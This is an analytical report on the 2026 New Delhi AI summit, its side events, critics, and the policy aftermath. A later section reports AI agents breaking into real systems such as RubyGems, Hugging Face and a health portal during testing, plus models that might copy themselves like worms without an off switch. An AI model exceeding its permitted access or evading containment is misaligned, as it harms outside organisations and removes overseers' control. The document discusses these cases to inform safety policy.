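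This account comes from two people in India's AI safety community who said they were new to policy. They named no panellist and did not report what anyone had told them, so nobody can check it. Any speakers who were franker over lunch may have been worried about jobs rather than loss of control. The pair's impression of the official sessions doesn't apply to the whole programme, since Russell and Tallinn spoke plainly about loss of control in the same building.

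They also criticised their own side, which makes their account more credible. They found AI Safety Connect better organised and more substantial than the summit, and its experts easy to approach. But several policymakers there who stressed the risks could not name any evidence or test result to support their concern.

### Who heard any of this?

| Event | Who could attend | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Informal AI safety gathering, 17 February | People who signed up, until the room was full | 30 to 40 |
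| AI Safety Connect's main day, 18 February | Invited guests, with a waiting list | About 250 |
| AI Safety Connect's industry evening, 19 February | Private, with a waiting list | Not published |
| AI Safety Connect's policymakers' panel, 20 February | People registered for the summit | 200 seats |

The summit was free and open to almost anyone. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 participants, compared with about 250 guests at the Imperial Hotel. More than 1,300 people had registered for the conference Russell's society was holding in Paris the following week.

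News coverage did little to widen the audience. Lokmat Times and Asianet Newsable published the same unedited report on the main day from the news agency ANI. The Tribune's article on the industry evening was also an ANI story, and it attributed its account to a press release. The coverage in these outlets was therefore largely the organisers' own version of events. International readers could easily have missed the subject. *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026), a report on the opening for the German broadcaster DW, covered concerns about job security and child safety.

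No side-event proposal seems to have made it into an official text. The declaration's passage on security was settled before the first of these meetings, so governments would have had to reopen it to add a red line or a response centre. AI Safety Connect closed its industry evening by asking companies to bring a commitment, a pilot project or a measurement to the next meeting, and no company made a pledge that evening. The Indian government did publish a short summary of the policymakers' panel, NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), on its e-governance division's site. The summary acknowledges that frontier AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it, but omits Tallinn's call for a slowdown. According to a disclaimer below it, the views are not necessarily official policy.

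## How did safety researchers and their critics judge the result?

People who judged the summit mostly agreed that it covered many subjects and that everything governments and companies agreed to there was voluntary. They disagreed about whether this was a failure. Many safety researchers thought it was, while the Indian organisers and their supporters answered that a summit in a developing country ought to start from other problems. Human rights groups were also unhappy, but mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Some of the sharpest judgments were forecasts, published in the week before the summit opened.

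### Was catastrophic risk sidelined?

Before the summit, Transformer predicted that the event would do little about frontier risk, because the series had strayed from its original purpose of tackling possible existential risks. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect told the outlet that he was "a bit worried that this broadening leads to a dilution" of what Bletchley had started. He said a good consultant who saw seven working groups would recommend pushing one thing, or maybe two. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, replied that the agenda was "quite wide and comprehensive", which did not address Miailhe's complaint that it covered too many subjects.

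Miailhe has a point about ministers' time, since a minister with eight hours of meetings and seven subjects can give each one little more than an hour. But a larger event can hold more total discussion of a subject even as the subject's share falls. Bletchley had one roundtable on loss of control. In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn all raised it inside the summit venue, and others discussed it at the Imperial Hotel. The decline was clearer in what governments put in writing.

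Transformer also suggested that New Delhi might be slightly better than Paris, since the organisers had at least kept frontier model safety on the agenda. This forecast was about half right. The programme included an hour on the International AI Safety Report and a panel on international safety coordination, but the declaration dropped the few references to safety that governments had kept in Paris.

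On 20 February, as the summit closed, Perrigo (2026) pointed out in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the companies' New Delhi Commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts on AI risks. He also reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had delivered their main-stage speeches, including warnings, to a hall that was more than half empty after a last-minute restriction on entry.

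Russell, speaking after the declaration came out, was milder. He told AFP that the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all", as Free Malaysia Today reported. He saw the summit as a first step and wanted countries to build on its voluntary agreements until they had binding legal ones that protected their people from unacceptable risks.

Eight months later there was little sign of the second step. Six large American companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September, but it had no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a news agency item based on Reuters. The New Delhi pledges are also a poor foundation for the laws Russell wants because they don't address catastrophic risk. If a parliament enacted them word for word, companies could still release a model that helps people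 build weapons.

Carnegie India published a podcast rebutting the critics on 19 June. Its host, Nidhi Singh, said the claim that the summit had left frontier risks behind was "not right" and attributed it partly to Western media coverage. Her guest, Balaraman Ravindran, had chaired the Safe and Trusted AI working group, so he was defending his own work. Their main evidence was the share of events that touched on safety, the working group's two documents, and the companies' pledges.

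None of the three is strong evidence about frontier risk. The share included events about access, and the documents cover testing tools and national policy. He counted the pledges on usage data as safety work because he regards job displacement as a safety issue. By that definition he is right, since the data could help governments plan for displacement. But critics had accused the summit of neglecting frontier risks, and data on how workers such as accountants use chatbots doesn't address that criticism.

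Ravindran, who chaired the summit's safety group, also conceded more than the podcast's introduction suggests. He was glad that the organisers had talked broadly about AI's impact "rather than only worrying about safety", and said they had kept the companies' commitments lightweight. Two companies, which he did not name, had still declined to sign. When Singh asked him for one document on AI safety that everyone should read, he chose the International AI Safety Report. He preferred the previous edition because he disagreed with many things in the current one, which the summit was supposed to showcase. He didn't say what he disagreed with.

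The summit's defenders could have made a stronger rebuttal by pointing out that Bengio presented the Report in the official programme and that Russell raised the loss of human control in front of two ministers. Those sessions show that the organisers let people who worry about frontier risk speak to an audience, but not that governments acted on what they heard.

### Should it have come first?

Ravindran's better argument was about priorities. He said existential risk is a fine topic for people who don't rely on AI for their most basic services. Where doctors are scarce, delaying the adoption of useful AI also harms people, and a summit that began with human extinction might persuade a health ministry to wait. He also rejected dealing with the dangers one at a time, because there are enough researchers to study existential risk and social harms simultaneously. This is reasonable, but it is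 equally a reason not to postpone work on loss of control until everyone has access to AI.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing start-up Humane Intelligence, welcomed the summit's tone. At its close she told Perrigo that no credible AI summit in the West would have used India's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". She liked that it made happiness, welfare and flourishing respectable subjects at a summit. Her view is compatible with taking catastrophic risk seriously, since a government can work on both.

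Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, an opinion piece from the same month, was more critical of warnings. It blamed "alarmist narratives", among other things, for shaking public confidence in AI, and expressed hope that the next summit would leave behind polarised debates about doom and blind acceleration. An alarming claim can damage confidence and still be true, and a calmer conversation does not make an AI system easier to control, though people can reasonably get tired of such debates.

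Rachel Adams had complained before the summit that the safety field left out the Global South. Her Global Centre on AI Governance helped launch the new research network for the region. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, agreed, telling Transformer that the field had not done a good job of bringing the Global South into the conversation. She called this a flaw.

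Neither of them said catastrophic risk was unimportant. Organisers could respond to their complaint by inviting more people from developing countries to discuss frontier risk, or by changing the subject to one those countries already cared about. The New Delhi organisers did some of the first but much more of the second. The difference matters for safety because a biosecurity official from Nairobi may know things about detecting an outbreak that a software engineer in San Francisco does not, but she can contribute that knowledge only if the meeting is about outbreaks.

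The usual reply to the argument that some countries have other priorities is that a catastrophe would affect them too. Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, said in September that India may not be building frontier models yet, "but India can certainly become the victim of one", according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*.

Whether this should change a government's priorities depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. If an event that would kill all of India's roughly 1.4 billion people had a one in a million chance of happening, which is Ravindran's figure, the expected loss would be 1,400 lives. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be 1.4 million. A health minister could reasonably treat malaria as more urgent than the smaller risk, but could hardly ignore the larger one. Nobody knows the true probability,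 so people who appear to disagree about the needs of the poor may actually disagree about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe.

They also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Ravindran doubted that AI would be ready to act independently within his lifetime. At the summit, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI could arrive within five years, as Perrigo reported, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought early superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Both men have reasons to make their products sound important, but a minister who believed either of them would want to discuss control now rather than leave it to her successors, as Ravindran's view would allow.

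Even a minister who thinks the risk is high may have little reason to spend a day on it, because she can't decide what OpenAI trains next year and could work on improving her country's clinics instead.

### Could so broad a summit do the work?

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought global action might not happen because most countries lack influence. Companies develop frontier AI in the United States, to a lesser extent in China, and almost nowhere else. Leicht told Perrigo at the end of the summit that those two countries could therefore manage largely without the others. He saw nothing that could force the leading countries into a global conversation.

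Events in New Delhi support his view. China was almost absent because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and the American delegation rejected global governance outright. Isabella Wilkinson of the British think tank Chatham House told Perrigo that the hard part was giving competing countries and companies an incentive to sit at the same table.

But Leicht's argument applies to any international summit, not just broad ones. The countries at Bletchley had no more power over American companies than those in New Delhi, yet they persuaded both the United States and China to sign a statement about catastrophic harm. A lack of leverage makes binding rules very hard to get, but it doesn't explain why governments in 2026 would not even name the danger. The change of administration in Washington is a more likely cause.

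Lucia Velasco proposed two tracks to address the problem, with a core group for the safety of advanced AI and a wider forum for its public uses. She told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense to talk to every country if the newest model in some facility had shown signs of rogue behaviour. A government is unlikely to reveal such behaviour to 90 others, some of which may want to exploit the weakness.

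Transformer wrote that Bletchley and Seoul had resembled the first track, and that Paris and New Delhi had moved the series towards the second track, which the UN and others already handled well. If so, the summits gave up work that only they were doing. The Network of AI safety institutes does some of it, but it has ten members, not including China.

A smaller group would make secrecy and speed easier, but it wouldn't give the United States a reason to join the talks. Michael Kratsios objected to global governance itself, not to the number of countries involved, though he might have found an agreement with a few allies easier to accept. A smaller group would also deny countries that could suffer from a failure any say in how to prevent it, which would formalize the exclusion Adams criticized in the safety field. The core group could reduce this problem by telling the wider group what dangers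 it had found and what it planned to do, while keeping the technical details to itself.

Others wanted the excluded countries to gain influence by acting together. A Bloomberg columnist, in a piece Mint published the week after the summit, described a deadlock in which the superpowers would not restrain themselves, companies would not choose to slow down, and everyone else signed empty statements for fear of missing out. The columnist proposed that middle powers such as India, Brazil and Canada form a coalition and let AI companies into their markets, schools, hospitals, courts and power grids only in return for measurable safety commitments. Bengio had said at a side event that it was up to these governments to unite and break the deadlock.

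This is the best answer to Leicht because it identifies something the leading companies want. In an invented example, independent tests would cost a developer $500 million in staff and delay, and the developer earns $200 million in India. It would do better to leave if India alone demanded the tests, but to pay for them if a dozen countries where it earns a total of $2 billion demanded them together.

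The coalition would be hard to maintain. Each member could attract investment by quietly offering easier terms than the others, and Kratsios was already in New Delhi offering countries American infrastructure of their own. Ravindran also wanted to use India's large market as leverage, but to secure access to the best models. He would have liked India to become the third country able to build them. A government can bargain for both access and safety, but it has to choose between them if a company refuses to give both.

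The columnist's first demands would not do much about catastrophe either. They are disclosure of training data and energy use, and independent evaluations before companies deploy AI in sensitive areas such as policing or politics. Incident reporting, also on the list, is more useful. More importantly, rules about what a company may sell don't automatically cover what it does in its own laboratory. A coalition concerned about loss of control would have to make market access depend on how a developer contains its unreleased models.

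Some people also made a modest case for continuing the summits. An unnamed expert on international governance told Transformer before the New Delhi summit that the most important thing was for another big event to follow. He said that if something bad happened in 2029 and everyone agreed they had to act, they would be grateful to have a summit series. Transformer thought gratitude for a forum's existence was a depressingly low bar. Others who spoke to Transformer hoped the summit would make officials more comfortable talking about frontier risks.

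During the New Delhi summit, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the next one in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. But an annual meeting is a slow way to respond to an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the next summit was eleven months away.

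### The rights groups' complaint

Human rights organisations judged the summit on how it dealt with existing dangers. Amnesty International said it had failed to secure concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" by governments and technology companies, according to *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, an article on the legal news site JURIST. Amnesty pointed to AI in predictive policing, biometric surveillance and welfare administration. It had warned in 2024 that automated welfare systems in India and elsewhere could cut people off from essential benefits because of bad data and too little human oversight. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the summit promised "little more than spectacle".

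Alanoca and Okolo, writing for Brookings in April, were more concerned with who could take part. They credited the organisers with opening the event to the public but listed the people it had left out. Alondra Nelson had noted that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She also found it paradoxical that an open summit kept civil society out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the technology executives were there. She said this on what Alanoca and Okolo call the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

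Karen Hao, a journalist who spoke on the same panel, warned that companies were taking control of the words people use to discuss AI. Altman could say he supported "regulation", for example, and mean voluntary standards. If no critic was present, nobody would ask him what he meant. This should worry safety researchers too, since a company can call almost anything a safety commitment.

Rights groups and safety researchers have both asked for binding rules and for oversight by people the companies do not pay. Alanoca and Okolo themselves saw "a clear move away from governance and safety", and they listed AI Safety Connect among the events where people sidelined by the main agenda could meet. But the two groups' remedies would often apply to different systems. For example, a ban on facial recognition in policing would protect many people but would not affect how Anthropic tests a model's knowledge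 of viruses.

Their criticism also weakens the defence that the organisers set catastrophic risk aside to concentrate on present harms, since the groups that work on those harms should then have been fairly satisfied. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions of lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effects on artists. Ravindran's argument from priorities can justify the summit's attention to access, but it is a weaker excuse for its thin treatment of all kinds of harm.

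### What the incidents of 2026 add

In the months after the summit, AI agents repeatedly got into real computer systems without permission. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, describes several cases. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Another OpenAI model hacked an Australian government portal for health data during internal training, according to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*.

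These cases show that capable agents sometimes exceed the limits people set for them, and that the containment around a test can fail. They fall short of loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because the developers could still stop the systems. They were also not severe misuse, since nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. Hassabis called such incidents "early warning shots" at an industry meeting in Dublin on 14 October, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. He thought they had not been major because today's systems "aren't that powerful yet", and that this could change in the next year or two.

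Anthropic's figures show three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At the same rate, a company that carried out a million runs would expect about 21 break-ins. The calculation is rough, because faults in how people set up the tests may explain the cases and the review may have missed others. Even so, a break-in that is unlikely in any single run can happen regularly at a company that constantly runs tests.

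Abhishek Singh's remark before the summit that "the worst has not come true" is still correct, but it is less comforting now. Ravindran's view has held up less well, though he gave it in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. He compared models' new ability to find and exploit software flaws by themselves to a black swan, an event that nobody could have planned for, and said people had not been expecting it. But some people had been expecting it. OpenAI had treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity two weeks before the summit, and Adam Beaumont of Britain's AI Security Institute told the panel on the Report that such abilities had grown quickly within weeks. If the summit had given frontier risk more time, more governments might have expected what happened.

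A stronger agreement at the India summit probably wouldn't have prevented the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other people's systems. Both companies had already signed the much more demanding Seoul Commitments. The weakness was in how they contained models during tests and training, which no summit text had covered in any detail.

Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, addressed that weakness in an open letter on 13 October. They wanted developers to keep new frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, with the register eventually made public. The signatories called industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to the news agency Report. Mathias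 Cormann of the OECD had suggested something similar to the register in New Delhi, but no government there took it up.

Microsoft, which had pledged language tests and usage data in February, was asking for regulation by October. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Dublin meeting that there were more safety rules for a carton of milk than for AI. He wanted companies to report incidents by law and to give AI agents "safety brakes" that users could operate, The Straits Times reported. He also cited an Anthropic report on small models that might soon copy themselves from device to device like a computer worm. Anthropic said such a worm would have no central off switch, and a brake that depends on the agent's cooperation would not help much either.

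### How India answered the calls for a slowdown

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. The Indian government had passed over this question in February. On 21 September, sources in the IT ministry told the Press Trust of India that there was "no reason" to pause the country's AI research, because India was not at the frontier. According to CNA, the government would keep focusing on applications and models that suited Indian needs.

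This is hard to fault as a statement about Indian research. India's models are far smaller than the leading ones, and pausing work on them would not protect anyone from a system built in California. But Amodei's proposal was about the frontier companies, and the ministry's sources did not say whether India wanted those companies to slow down or would help make that happen.

Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian policy institute, gave CNA a similar answer. He said the danger for most Indian workers was that AI would spread too little, and that restraint at home would not stop foreign firms from selling AI to Indian customers. He is right on both counts, but India could oppose slowing the spread of existing tools and still support slowing the development of more powerful ones. If restraint by one country achieves little, that is also an argument for an international agreement.

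MK argued for such an agreement shortly after leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi. Their declaration mentioned AI risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development. MK wanted India to open talks with the United States, China and others on a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and agreed thresholds would trigger further tests or a halt. MK wanted India to ask for wider access to AI in return, because a pause alone would preserve the American and Chinese lead. The proposal would combine restraint and wider access, which people at the summit had tended to treat as competing aims.

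Other Indian commentators wanted their government to play a larger role. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* urged the government to use the sudden attention to shape AI safety for emerging economies. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column named after the Indian principle of non-violence, carried the subheading "India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". Few people in the country's official debate had used such language in February.

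The government has moved too, though mostly on domestic matters. In September, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called for human oversight of AI and named the risk that AI systems might not share human goals, according to the Hindustan Times. Her remarks came closer to describing loss of control than anything Indian leaders said from the summit's main stage. The simpler explanation for them is the news that month, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction, though she may have had the summit's discussions in mind.

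Ministry officials also said that companies already had to report AI-related cyber incidents and that the government was tightening the rules on how quickly and in what detail they must report them (Kumari, *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, Business Standard). According to Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026), the government was saying by the end of September that India might need a dedicated AI law. Pattanaik wants the law to follow the EU in setting stricter duties for riskier uses, and to hold the state to the same standard as business. Such a law may or may not cover frontier models.

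India's AI Safety Institute has made slower progress. The government said on 29 July, more than five months after the summit, that it was still setting the institute up. The Free Press Journal quotes Mali's warning that the institute is not a regulator with power to license frontier models or order a shutdown. It could still give the government its own staff who can judge whether a foreign model is dangerous, which the government lacked in February.

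### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Geneva's exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, lists the government's two priorities as AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned to the official description, but it applies to the use of AI, and the incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still training and testing their models. The omission of development may be an accident of the English wording, because *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick, describes the second priority as covering development as well as use.

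Switzerland has budgeted about six million francs for the event and expects companies to pay part of the cost. To save money, it will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government. This could reduce the summit's authority but need not weaken its statement. In Seoul in 2024, ministers rather than leaders agreed the most detailed text on catastrophic risk that the series has produced. Officials may have more time for the subject if they don't need to find wording for 20 leaders.

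The minister in charge is a more serious obstacle for anyone who wants rules. Albert Rösti, whose department covers communications, told an industry meeting on 15 September that the state should do only as much as necessary and that companies should write their own standards for trustworthy AI. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* reports that he saw American companies' calls to slow down as a good sign, since serious damage would also ruin their reputations. Fear for its reputation makes a company careful, but less so when it believes a rival will take its customers if it waits, which is why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

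Rösti wants a joint declaration in Geneva that governments can develop further in the United Arab Emirates a year later. Russell had hoped for similar progress when he said countries should build on voluntary agreements. Whether this approach produces progress on catastrophic risk depends on what the Geneva text contains, since a second declaration can only develop what the first one mentions.

People who assessed the New Delhi summit want different things from the Swiss organisers. Ravindran hopes they will keep the focus on the Global South and find more money to carry out what the summit decides. Alanoca and Okolo want them to let civil society groups help write the agenda and to give financial support to people who could not otherwise afford to attend in one of the world's most expensive cities. None of these requests is about frontier risk, though they don't rule out addressing it.

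The agenda is not final, and BAKOM describes the framework as open enough to take account of new developments. BAKOM's delegate for the summit, Fabiola Gianotti, spent ten years running CERN, a physics laboratory that many governments fund and supervise together. Before the summit, governments, businesses, researchers and civil society groups can hold preparatory meetings under the name "Road to Geneva". The scientists who signed the October letter could use one to present containment standards to the officials who will draft the declaration.
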